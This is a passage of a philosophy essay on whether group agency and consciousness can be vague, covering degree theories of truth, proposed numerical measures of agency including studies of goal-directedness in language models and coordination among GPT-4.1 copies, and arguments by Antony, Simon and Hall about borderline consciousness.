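"S50 is a group agent" is 0.4 true, and "S50 is not a group agent" is 0.6 true. By the fuzzy rule, the contradiction "S50 is a group agent and S50 is not a group agent" is 0.4 true, the same as "S50 is a group agent" alone. "S50 is a group agent or it is not" is only 0.6 true. Fuzzy logicians sometimes reply that people do say of a borderline case that it is and it isn't. But people who say this usually seem to mean that it is in some respects and isn't in others, which is not a contradiction.

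The stricter "and" gives the contradiction the value 0.4 + 0.6 − 1, which is 0. But it causes trouble elsewhere. S52 has the value 0.48 and S53 has 0.52, so "S53 is not a group agent" is also 0.48 true. Compare two sentences:

- S52 is a group agent, and S52 is a group agent.
- S52 is a group agent, and S53 is not a group agent.

The first only repeats the same claim, so it should be 0.48 true. The second should be wholly false, because S53 is more tightly coupled than S52. But both join two parts that are each 0.48 true, so any truth-functional rule must give them the same value. The ordinary "and" makes both 0.48 true, and the stricter one makes both wholly false. This is a numerical version of Fine's argument about the red and pink blob, and no change to the rule for "and" can answer it.

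The rule for "or" has a similar fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't sincerely say that a man is tall, or that he is of average height, but can say that he is one or the other. The combined claim is safer than either half alone, but the fuzzy rule makes it only as true as the truer half.

### An exact value at every step

Critics also object to the precision of "0.4". It is as hard to see how speakers could have set S50's value at 0.4 rather than 0.41 as how they could have put the cutoff at S53. The theory was supposed to avoid a hidden cutoff, but it replaces one sharp change with 25 smaller ones, and Mark Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Two of these changes are still boundaries of the old kind, since S41 is the first system that is a group agent to any degree and S65 is the first that wholly is one.

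One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that iterating a bad idea sometimes improves it. A triangle is a poor model of a circle, a hexagon is better, and a polygon with a thousand sides is good enough for most purposes, though its corners correspond to nothing in the circle. The exact values could likewise be artifacts of the model. Dominic Hyde similarly uses infinitely many values as a formal device without believing in degrees of truth. Treating the values this way makes their exactness harmless, but it weakens the explanation of the sorites, which was that the conditionals seem true because they are nearly true.

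Using numbers for degrees of truth also has the unwelcome consequence that, for any two sentences, either one is truer than the other or they are equally true. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. Similarly, neither "an ant colony is an agent" nor "a loosely run committee is an agent" may be truer than the other, and they need not be equally true.

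### Edgington's verities

Edgington keeps the degrees but rejects fuzzy logic's rules for combining them. She calls her degrees verities, meaning closeness to clear truth, and treats them like probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is therefore the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true.

Suppose we decide to count S60 as a group agent. This rules out the five thresholds above S60 and leaves the 20 from S41 to S60. S50 is a group agent on ten of those, so "S50 is a group agent" has the value 0.5 given that S60 is one, and "S60 and S50 are both group agents" has the value 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If we decide instead to count S50 as a group agent, we can't also count it as not being one, so "S50 is and is not a group agent" has the value 0.4 × 0, or 0.

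| Sentence | Fuzzy rules | Edgington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S50 is a group agent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| S50 is a group agent and it is not | 0.4 | 0 |
| S50 is a group agent or it is not | 0.6 | 1 |
| S50 is a group agent and S60 is not | 0.2 | 0 |
| If S50 is not a group agent, neither is S51 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| No step in the series makes a difference | 0.96 | 0 |

(The fifth row reads "if A then B" as "it is not the case that A is true and B is not". If its value were instead the value of B given A, the last conditional in the borderline range, from S64 to S65, would be wholly false.)

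Edgington also has an account of how the sorites argument goes wrong. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion never exceeds the sum of the improbabilities of its premises, and the same holds for verities. Ten premises with a value of 0.9 each can therefore lead to a conclusion with a value of 0, and so can 25 premises with a value of 0.96 each. Edgington compares this to an author who is confident of every sentence in her book but says in the preface that the book must contain a mistake.

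Keefe argues that the comparison fails at the last row of the table. The author doesn't believe that all her sentences are true, whereas most people do believe that no single step makes a difference. That general claim is wholly false on Edgington's theory, so near-truth can't explain why it seems true. Edgington replies that the long version of the argument is the basic one, and that we understand the general claim through its instances. But hardly anyone has considered the step from S57 to S58 separately. People accept that step because one kind of decision seems too small a difference to matter, which is a reason for accepting the general claim directly. Keefe is right about this, and it leaves degree theorists with an awkward choice. The fuzzy rules explain why the tolerance premise is attractive but make contradictions partly true, while Edgington's rules treat contradictions correctly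 but don't explain the premise's attraction.

Each verity in the table equals the share of the 25 thresholds on which the sentence is true, so a supervaluationist may ask what the theory adds. Keefe thinks such degrees are unnecessary, since we can decide whether to rely on a premise by asking whether it is true on every threshold. But this overlooks one advantage of degrees, which is that Edgington can say "S60 is a group agent" is closer to the truth than "S50 is a group agent", while supervaluationists give both sentences the same status.

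It remains unclear what verities are. Edgington does not explain where they come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) try to explain this by representing concepts as parts of a space and deriving verities from how the concepts relate to one another. Edgington denies that verities are new truth values, and suggests that her theory and the classical one describe the same thing without competing. *Verities and truth-values* argues that the theories do compete, because the classical theory conflicts with plausible principles about how verities relate to truth values.

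### Vagueness as closeness in truth

In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith defines a word as vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the relevant respects, applying the word to one is very nearly as true as applying it to the other. "Group agent" meets this definition on the values used here, since its degree of truth never differs by more than 0.04 between neighbours in the series. "Heavier than one kilogram" doesn't, because a difference of one gram can change it from wholly false to wholly true. According to Smith, epistemicists and supervaluationists both leave out what makes a word vague, because on their accounts its application changes completely at a single step.

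Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, replies that a word can be vague even if how true it is of something sometimes jumps. If two people agree to meet for lunch shortly after midday, "He's late" may go from 0.6 true to 0.8 true as the clock reaches quarter past, because people pay attention to quarter hours, yet "late" is still vague. Similarly, if people attach special importance to sharing half of all decisions, "group agent" might become noticeably truer at S50 without becoming precise. The objection seems right against Smith's claim to have defined vagueness, but it doesn't show that words without such jumps, like "heap", are vague for any reason other than the one Smith gives.

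Smith answers the worry about exact values by saying that several ways of assigning degrees are acceptable and nothing makes any one of them correct. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, Williams (2011) describes them as a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. For example, squaring all the values used so far gives a second assignment. It rises more slowly at first, so S50 is only 0.16 true and S60 is 0.64 true, but it still goes from 0 to 1 without a large jump. On Smith's view, there is no fact about whether the value for S50 is 0.4 or 0.16.

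This removes the hidden facts. But if it is acceptable for nothing to settle which assignment of degrees is right, a supervaluationist can say it is equally acceptable for nothing to settle which threshold is right. Smith replies that unsettled boundaries and abrupt changes are separate problems. Allowing many thresholds solves the first but not the second, because on each threshold the programs still become a group agent all at once. Someone who doesn't object to that, given that no particular threshold is the real one, has little reason to add degrees.

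Smith keeps the ordinary fuzzy rules for "not", "and" and "or", so the contradiction about S50 is still 0.4 true on the first assignment. He recovers classical logic by redefining a valid argument as one whose conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever its premises are all more than 0.5 true. No contradiction is more than 0.5 true, so none can meet the condition on premises.

Smith treats "if" differently from Łukasiewicz, so the figure of 0.96 doesn't hold for him. He takes "if A then B" to mean "not A, or B". The conditional from S52 to S53 then has the value 0.48, the only one of the hundred below 0.5. On the second assignment, the least true conditional is the one from S57 to S58. The sorites argument is valid and has one bad premise, whose position depends on the assignment, much as in supervaluationism. But a conditional that is 0.48 true isn't nearly true, so near-truth can't explain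 why it seems true. Keefe therefore concludes that Smith is less able than Edgington to explain the paradox.

Williams finds a conflict between this logic and Smith's account of belief. Smith thinks our confidence in a sentence should match how true we expect it to be. Someone who knew that S50 had the value 0.4 should then be 40 percent confident that it both is and is not a group agent. But that is a contradiction on Smith's definition, and logic normally requires us to reject contradictions completely. Williams instead recommends degrees based on shares of precisifications, which is close to Edgington's approach. This seems better for "group agent" because it handles the links between cases correctly, though it does not explain why the tolerance premise is appealing.

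### What a 0.4 agent owes

Suppose the customer injured by a common decision of the managers in S50 has lost £10,000. If only an agent can owe compensation, and S50 would owe all of it if it were an agent, then "S50 owes £10,000" is 0.4 true. It doesn't follow that "S50 owes £4,000" is true, because the partly true claim is still about the whole £10,000. That inference needs a moral principle that people should scale a burden to how true it is that someone bears it.

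Such a principle has some appeal. Without it, a group organised as in S52 might pay nothing and one organised as in S53 might pay everything, whereas the principle adds £400 to the group's share for each further shared kind of decision. If the members owe whatever the group doesn't, they pay the remaining £6,000 and the customer recovers her whole loss. The fuzzy rules make even this harder to justify than it should be, because they make "the group or its members owe the £10,000" only 0.6 true, while Edgington's rules make it wholly true.

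Blame is less suited to being scaled by degree of truth. "It is a group agent" is wholly true of both S65 and S100, so scaling blame this way would blame them equally. But the people in S100 settle everything together and could have foreseen the injury more easily, which seems a good reason to blame their group more. Blame here depends on how much control the group had, and control may keep increasing after "group agent" is wholly true, just as height can keep increasing after "tall" is wholly true. If S50 deserves less blame than S100, its weaker control explains this better than the partial truth of "It is a group agent" does.

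Some duties can't be scaled. A group either has to appear in court or doesn't, and a contract it signed either binds it or is void. For these duties a court needs a cutoff. If the court requires "this is a group agent" to be more than half true, it will hold S53 to its contracts and release S52, just as the epistemicist's court would. But for the degree theorist, there is no hidden fact about the cutoff that the court could get wrong. The court chooses the cutoff for practical reasons, so it can choose different ones for different duties. It might ask a group to apologise at 0.3 but refuse to dissolve it below 0.9. The managers of S52 can still fairly complain that they lost a contract because of a difference of 0.04 in degree of truth.

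## Whether agency can be measured on one scale

If agency is a quantity like height, it should be measurable. Researchers have proposed several measures, mostly for AI systems. Another obvious measure, for the coupling series, is the number of decisions that the programs share.

### What a measure needs

A measure of agency would need four things:

- a zero, for systems that have no agency at all;
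- an order, so that of any two systems either one has more agency or they have the same amount;
- meaningful differences, so that equal gaps in the numbers stand for equal gaps in agency;
- a reason to think that it measures agency and not something that merely accompanies it.

Some useful scales only rank things, so equal gaps between their numbers need not represent equal differences in what they measure. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than that between corundum and topaz.

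The number of shared decisions meets every requirement except the last. It is zero in S0, it puts any two systems in order, and S60 exceeds S50 by exactly as much as S50 exceeds S40. But S2 and J2 share equally many decisions, and only J2 is a serious candidate for containing a group agent, so the number measures sharing rather than agency.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One kind of measure builds on Dennett's test of whether ascribing goals helps to predict behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this test into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other.

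To score a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, they first set a baseline. Someone who knew nothing about the mouse's goals would give each of the two directions a probability of 1/2, and the natural logarithm of 1/2 is −0.69. They then look for the best prediction that assumes the mouse is after cheese. Because the mouse may be imperfect, they consider cheese-seekers of every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows. The best match is the one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. The score is the improvement over the baseline, −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19.

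| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 0 |
| 80 percent | 0.19 |
| 100 percent | 0.69 |
| 20 percent | 0.19 |

The mouse in the last row avoids cheese, but it gets the same score as a mouse that seeks cheese because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign for avoidance.

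The differences between scores are meaningful as differences in evidence. Each score is the average evidence per trial that the mouse is pursuing the goal and not moving at random. Going from 80 to 100 percent therefore adds more than twice as much as going from 50 to 80. The maximum score also grows with the size of the problem. A mouse that makes ten perfect left-or-right choices can score 6.9, ten times as much as a mouse that makes one, but it is probably not ten times as much of an agent.

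The same is true of the zero. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine taking away the mouse's cheese. Nothing the mouse does can now affect whether it gets any, so its score for cheese-seeking is 0, however much it wants some. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so that random and purposeful movement look alike. These cases are less damaging if a score of 0 means "no evidence", which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret low scores. But a measure of agency needs a zero that means "no agency", which this interpretation doesn't provide.

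The score also depends on how we describe the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid by extending the target area from one square to four and scoring a policy that was optimal for each target. The score for reaching the target area fell as the area grew, because more policies do well at an easier task. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to be pursuing those squares in particular. At the extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues sensibly avoid this result by excluding a system's own actions from the goals they consider, but the investigator has to decide to do so.

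Any score for goal-directedness reflects the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, but that fit is a fact anyone can check once we have chosen the variables and the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples do show that we have to choose the variables and goals first. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win within the hour may play the same match, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which goal to score.

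Later work has tried to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives two different mice the same score of 0.19. One has a poor nose, always goes where the smell seems strongest, and is right 80 percent of the time. The other has a perfect nose but sometimes doesn't bother to follow it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the use a model makes of its abilities. On this definition the first mouse is fully goal-directed and the second is not. The researchers estimate a model's abilities on separate subtasks, then compare its performance on a larger task with what those abilities would allow. Most of the language models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks for representations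 of the goal inside the model, on the grounds that behaviour identifies a goal only under assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet, such as optimal pursuit of the goal and perfect generalisation to new surroundings.

### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* extends the idea of prediction to groups. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond simulated five countries with a total of a thousand citizens, who vote on how much their country may pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting pollution from all the citizens' choices. They then tried to predict the same results with a simpler model that treats each country as a single agent with one set of preferences. They compared this model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution level before the change.

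| Voting rule | Reduction in error from treating countries as agents |
| --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0 percent |
| Median | 88.6 percent |
| Random dictator | −9.3 percent |

(Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, voters pay for the effect their vote has on others, which gives them a reason to report their preferences honestly. Under the median rule the middle vote wins, and under the random dictator rule one citizen, chosen by lot, decides.)

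The order is plausible. A country whose policy depends on a lottery among its citizens doesn't behave as if it had stable preferences of its own. But it would be odd to read its score of −9.3 percent as less than no agency, and a different baseline would have moved the zero. The gap between 95.0 and 88.6 percent is also hard to interpret. The simpler model assumes that changing the citizens' preferences affects only one part of a country's preferences. The researchers know this holds under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, but not under the median rule, so the lower figure may partly reflect a poorer model.

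We can trivially treat anything as an agent by supposing that it is indifferent between all outcomes, since whatever it does is then optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that an agent's behaviour change in at least some circumstances. They also show that the same group can count as an agent under one notion of rational choice but not under another.

### Information that only the group carries

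The other kind of measure, which doesn't refer to goals, is how much we can learn from the members of a group together that we can't learn from any of them alone. For example, suppose a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, we learn nothing about whether the light is on from one switch, but can work it out from both. Such information is called synergistic. Two thermometers in the same room carry redundant information, because we can learn the temperature from either. Information that only one source carries is called unique.

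Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as the test of whether a whole is more than the sum of its parts. For two sources, the total information about a target divides as follows:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

We can calculate the total, the information from A alone (redundant plus unique to A) and the information from B alone (redundant plus unique to B). That gives three equations for four unknowns, so we have to define one of the four separately. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the information from A and the information from B. There are other definitions, and Riedl and Rosas report that some of the properties people want in a definition are incompatible. The theory also doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to predict or how far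 ahead to predict it. With six or more sources the full calculation becomes unmanageable, so a study of a hundred programs would need shortcuts, such as examining them in pairs.

### Ten language models guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used such shortcuts to investigate when a collection of language models is more than an aggregate. In each group, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical proposals always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach a target such as 253, some copies have to propose higher numbers than others.

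Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition the models received only the rules. In the persona condition each model also received a character, with a name, an occupation and personal values. In the third condition they received characters and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

He used three main measures. One examines every pair of agents and calculates how much synergistic information their current guesses carry about their next guesses. Another takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts how well each agent's current guess predicts it:

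score = I(group now; group next) − Σ I(agent k now; group next)

Here I stands for the information one thing carries about another. A positive score means the group's state predicts more than the sum of its members' separate contributions. The remaining measure is how much three agents' current guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error.

| Condition | Group beyond its members | What three agents reveal |
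| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | above 0 (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | about 0 (p = 0.974) |
| Persona | above 0 (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | about 0 (p = 0.846) |
| Persona and instruction | above 0 (p = 0.02) | above 0 (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

(A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the true value were 0.)

The synergy between pairs was also above its chance level in every condition, so by the tests for synergy, even the plain groups were more than the sum of their members. Yet Riedl describes the plain groups as uncoordinated, and he concludes that only the instruction to think about others turned the models into a stable collective with complementary roles. He bases this conclusion on the results for sets of three agents and on a separate test of whether agents kept to distinct habits of guessing. When a set of three did provide information, it provided hardly more than the best pair within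 it, so the stability came from agents lining up in pairs rather than from a more intricate pattern.

The evidence is stronger for the groups as a population than for any one of them. On the score for the group beyond its members, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed a test at the 5 percent level, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The very small p-values come from pooling the groups. The three conditions also didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Three other large models gave similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting and undershooting. Riedl acknowledges that he used a single task and that working mainly with pairs will miss some kinds of synergy.

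Riedl also warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it occurs in very simple systems. The landing light's two switches, for example, have as much synergy as two switches can have, but they have no aims. A group agent can also get a low score. Suppose every program in S100 holds a copy of the common plan, and the plan carries one bit of information about what the chain will do next. The group's state then carries one bit, each of the hundred programs carries the same bit, and the score is 1 − 100 = −99. Riedl and Rosas note that redundancy can push the score below zero in this way. The score can still be useful as a screen for hidden synergy, but as a measure of agency it would put one of the clearest group agents in the series at the bottom.

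### When features pull apart

Perhaps no single quantity is enough, and a measure of agency should combine several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals and generality, and give each system a profile instead of a total. To see why a total would be a problem, suppose that we score two groups from 0 to 1 on the three things that the programs in the coupling series come to share:

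| | Shared record | Shared aims | Joint plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

X might be a research network whose members pool all their data but agree on little else, and Y a political campaign whose members want the same thing but are poorly informed. If the record has half the weight and the other two features have a quarter each, X scores 0.675 and Y scores 0.575. If the aims have half the weight instead, X scores 0.525 and Y scores 0.625. X scores higher than Y whenever the record has more weight than the aims, and lower whenever it has less.

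If both weightings are acceptable, more facts about X and Y would not settle which group is more of an agent. Égré traces this vagueness about weighting to Alston and Burks. A supervaluationist can treat each weighting as a precisification and say that neither group is definitely more of an agent.

Using a weighted average at all is open to question. A library catalogue might score 1 for its record and 0 for aims and plan, for a total of 0.5 when the record counts for half. That is close to Y's total, although a catalogue isn't an agent. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a 0 on any feature makes the total 0, and it fits List and Pettit's view that an agent must meet every condition. It also puts Y ahead, by 0.21 to 0.162. But the features can still be weighted by raising each score to the power of its weight before multiplying, and if the record again counts for half, X leads by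 0.62 to 0.57.

All these calculations work only if 0.1 means as much on one feature as on another. Many actual ratings don't support this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test on which a system is at level 0 for purpose if it merely reacts, at level 1 if it can restate its goals but is easily redirected, and at level 2 if it maintains them over a short period. These levels have an order, but nothing shows that the step from 0 to 1 is as big as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging them with levels on other features would treat the two steps as equal.

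### Is one feature basic?

We could avoid weighting the features of agency if one were basic and the others mattered only because they contributed to it. In a separate post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency and call adaptation the most important. An agent adapts when it changes its behaviour because that behaviour would have different consequences. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because water makes it green, and he would water it less if the grass needed less water. If adaptation is basic, we can investigate how much a shared record and shared aims each help X and Y to adapt, instead of deciding how much one is worth compared with the other.

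Measuring agency by adaptation is the best answer to the weighting problem, and it suits group agency well because adaptation is close to the flexibility that Pettit requires of agents. But MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the speed of adaptation, its effectiveness, the range of changes it can cope with, and the range of goals it can serve. A campaign might respond to bad news within an hour but be helpless if the election were postponed, while a research network might take months to adjust to any change but survive nearly all of them. Weighing speed against range is no easier than weighing records against aims. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether a small set of independent dimensions underlies the rest, and if there is more than one such dimension, the weighting problem remains.

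### Agency without an ideal

Another way to get a single scale is to describe a perfect agent and measure how close everything else comes to it, but Millgram (2019) argues in *Bounded Agency* that there is no such ideal. He thinks the core of agency is determination, which means staying on course despite obstacles and distractions. If he kicks a ball towards his car, wind or children may stop it, but if he walks there himself, he goes round the children and arrives.

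Determination depends on surroundings. Someone who lives by plans does well where other people are predictable and there is money for emergencies, but badly in a failed state, where plans collapse. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can find new aims when old ones become pointless, but can easily become addicted to a drug, to which a pure planner would be immune. Which of them is more of an agent therefore depends on where they live. The same holds for the hundred programs. S100 carries out its plans better than S70 when the connections between the shops are reliable, but S70 may do better when they often fail, because its programs still make thirty kinds of decision for themselves.

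One might reply that an ideal agent would change its whole way of deciding to suit its surroundings. Millgram answers with the title character of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. To fit in properly, Zelig would have to act from fear in a hostile town and from shared ideals in a new commune. Millgram doubts we can make sense of the idea that Zelig has the same stake in fitting in throughout, or even the same mission. That doubt seems hasty, since people often take a job for the money and stay because they believe in it, without changing what they are trying to do. Millgram allows that some changes like this succeed, and claims only that we have no general account of what would stay the same through endless changes.

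The argument also leaves room for measures that need no ideal. Length has a zero but no perfect maximum, and agency could be similar. Agency's dependence on surroundings is the bigger obstacle, because an overall score would have to average over possible environments, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give a failed state compared with a stable one. Millgram recommends studying kinds of agency one by one, as early botanists and zoologists studied organisms. This approach allows for measuring how well planners plan or how quickly committees correct their mistakes, as long as nobody expects the results to fit on a single scale.

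### An order without a starting point

Some comparisons come out the same under every reasonable choice of weights. A group Z that scored 0.9 for its record, 0.7 for its aims and 0.6 for its plan would match or beat both X and Y on every feature, so it would be at least as much of an agent as either. The features probably support at most a partial order, in which some pairs of groups can't be ranked.

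Even a perfect measure, with a single number for every system, would not show where agency begins. Zero is an unlikely threshold, because a system needs very little to score above it. A mouse that heads for the cheese 51 percent of the time scores 0.0002 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and if any positive score were enough, that mouse would be a cheese-seeking agent. The coupling series also has no sudden jump that could mark the threshold. S53 would score slightly higher than S52, and people who knew both scores could still disagree about which systems are agents.

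## Arguments that consciousness cannot be vague, and the replies

If agency is vague, one might expect phenomenal consciousness to be vague too, since brains differ in small steps between species and change in small steps as a person wakes up. Yet many philosophers who accept borderline cases of baldness think that borderline consciousness makes no sense. They say that either there is something it is like to be a snail or there isn't.

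Philosophers who argue that consciousness cannot be vague often compare it to a lamp, which is on if it gives any light at all, however dim. Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, develops this comparison. He denies only that it can be vague whether a creature has any experience at all at a given moment. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, and that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. Schwitzgebel, who defends borderline consciousness, adds that one can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. All of these cases are consistent with Simon's claim because they involve some experience.

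Part of the intuition's appeal may come from logic alone. Geoffrey Hall (2022) points out in *Is Consciousness Vague?* that "everything is either conscious or not conscious" follows from classical logic, so it doesn't show that consciousness is precise. "S50 is a group agent or it is not" has the same form, and epistemicists and supervaluationists accept it even though S50 is a borderline case. An argument for a sharp boundary therefore needs a premise that is true of consciousness but false of baldness. Michael Antony and Simon have each tried to supply one.

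### Antony on understanding a vague word

Antony starts from what people must grasp to understand a vague word. He makes his two main arguments in separate papers, and Chin (2015) reconstructs and criticises both in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*.

*Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Antony 2006) argues that understanding a vague term tells us roughly where its borderline cases are. Anyone who understands "red" knows roughly which shades are borderline and can't seriously entertain the idea that black is one of them, and nobody who understands "child" wonders whether a 70-year-old is a borderline case. But someone who understands "conscious creature" can imagine, with Descartes, that only humans are conscious, or that the boundary lies near fish, or that plants are conscious too. Antony takes this to suggest that "conscious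 creature" isn't really vague, since understanding it doesn't direct us to any particular range of borderline cases.

Chin replies that Antony never explains why we should be able to find the borderline cases of every vague word in this way. We expect to learn more from science about which creatures are conscious, so it isn't surprising that we keep many possibilities open. The reply seems right. If we don't know what consciousness depends on, we won't know where its borderline cases are, but there could still be some.

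Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, makes a more elaborate argument. To conceive of borderline baldness, we can imagine a row of people with less and less hair. Everyone in the row is a person with a head and some quantity of hair, perhaps none, and the quantity changes gradually until we reach someone who is clearly bald. Antony thinks we must be able to imagine a row like this for any vague word we understand. For "conscious", he can't find anything suitable to vary along the row:

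- Having a point of view, or having sensations, already implies being conscious. Members of the row that aren't clearly conscious can't clearly have these features.
- Brain activity doesn't imply consciousness, but Antony thinks it isn't part of our ordinary concept either. That concept has to be neutral between materialism, dualism (on which experience is something over and above the physical) and idealism (on which the physical is ultimately mental).
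- Intensity and duration can vary, but a faint or brief experience is still an experience.

Chin objects to Antony's treatment of brain activity. A dualist can agree that conscious people have active brains while denying that the activity is all there is to their experience, and an idealist can agree while holding that brains are ultimately mental. So one can imagine a series of creatures, each with less brain activity than the last, without assuming physicalism, dualism or idealism.

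This meets Antony's requirement as he states it, but a critic could object that a row of brains doesn't show why creatures in the middle should be borderline conscious, the way the row of heads shows why some people are borderline bald. Simon, who agrees with Antony's conclusion, thinks the requirement has two readings and fails on both. If it is only that all members of the row share some features, it is too easy to meet, because they all exist. If it is that some feature's variation explains which members are clear cases and which are borderline, it is much stronger and needs its own defence. Simon mentions an objection by Brit Brogaard that on this stronger reading even "bald" would not be vague.

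### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon replaces Antony's requirement with one about explaining individual cases. Among ordinary European men, someone who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall". His height explains why he is borderline, because a speaker who fully understands "tall" can see from the figure that it would be wrong to insist that he is tall or that he isn't. An income of about $200,000 can do the same for "rich", and an exact shade between red and orange can do it for "orange". Simon calls a description that explains a borderline case in this way a positive characterization. "Borderline case of 'tall'" is not one, because it labels the man borderline without explaining why.

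The argument also uses philosophers' zombies, which are imaginary beings physically just like humans but without any experience. Many philosophers think we can coherently conceive of zombies even if they couldn't really exist. In slightly simplified form, Simon argues as follows:

1. Every borderline case of every predicate has a positive characterization.
2. Anyone who knew all the rules for using "conscious" could deduce, from a positive characterization of a borderline case, that the being described isn't definitely without experience.
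3. No physical or functional description allows this deduction, because we can conceive of a being that fits the description and definitely has no experience.
4. So no physical or functional description is a positive characterization of borderline consciousness.
5. No other description is one either.
6. So consciousness has no borderline cases.

If step 4 is right, it rules out most of the examples philosophers have suggested, including slugs, fish, a brain whose neurons move further and further apart, and a signal almost strong enough for the brain to broadcast widely.

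Simon supports step 5 by elimination. Some descriptions of experience leave it open whether there is an exact cutoff. Michael Tye once suggested a listener who hears quieter and quieter sounds until she is unsure whether she has heard one. It may be vague whether she is still hearing anything, but her experience may also have stopped at an exact point without her noticing. Other descriptions raise the same problem again. Suppose someone either feels pain or feels nothing, and it is vague which. Then it is vague whether she is conscious, but we now need a positive characterization of a case that is borderline between pain and nothing.

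In familiar arguments against physicalism, philosophers claim that if we can conceive of zombies, they are possible, and therefore experience is something beyond the physical. Simon doesn't need the step from conceivable to possible. His argument also applies to the many physicalists who accept that nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, and who explain this by something peculiar about our concepts.

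Simon allows an exception if Russellian monism is true. On that view, physics describes the structure and behaviour of matter but not its inner nature, on which consciousness depends. Concepts of that inner nature might one day supply the missing characterizations. Simon also leaves room for indeterminacy that isn't vagueness. Schwitzgebel reports that David Papineau compares "conscious" to a word for whale oil whose users come across a petroleum product that looks and works just the same. Their usage may not settle whether the word covers the new product. Similarly, it may be unsettled which of several physical properties "conscious" refers to, and so whether a silicon copy of a person would count as conscious.

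Physicalists have most reason to question the first premise. Suppose, as Simon considers, that consciousness is identical to a brain oscillation of roughly 40 cycles per second. A borderline case of "roughly 40 cycles per second" would then be a borderline case of consciousness. Simon replies that this description isn't a positive characterization, because the identity, rather than the rules for using "conscious", explains why the case is borderline. But if the identity were true, the case would still be borderline, with or without a positive characterization. Anyone with good evidence for such an identity would therefore have a reason to reject Simon's first premise, even if she could easily conceive of zombies.

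### Borderline cases nobody can recognise

Hall's main reply concerns the idea that borderline cases can always be recognised. He argues that this idea can't be true even of ordinary vague words. The derivation needs two assumptions about a word F:

1. If something is a borderline case of F, an informed and competent speaker could know that it is.
2. If it is borderline whether something is so, nobody can know that it is so.

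Now suppose it is borderline whether Al is a borderline case of "tall".

3. By the second assumption, nobody can know that Al is a borderline case.
4. By the first assumption, if Al were a borderline case, someone could know it. So Al isn't a borderline case.

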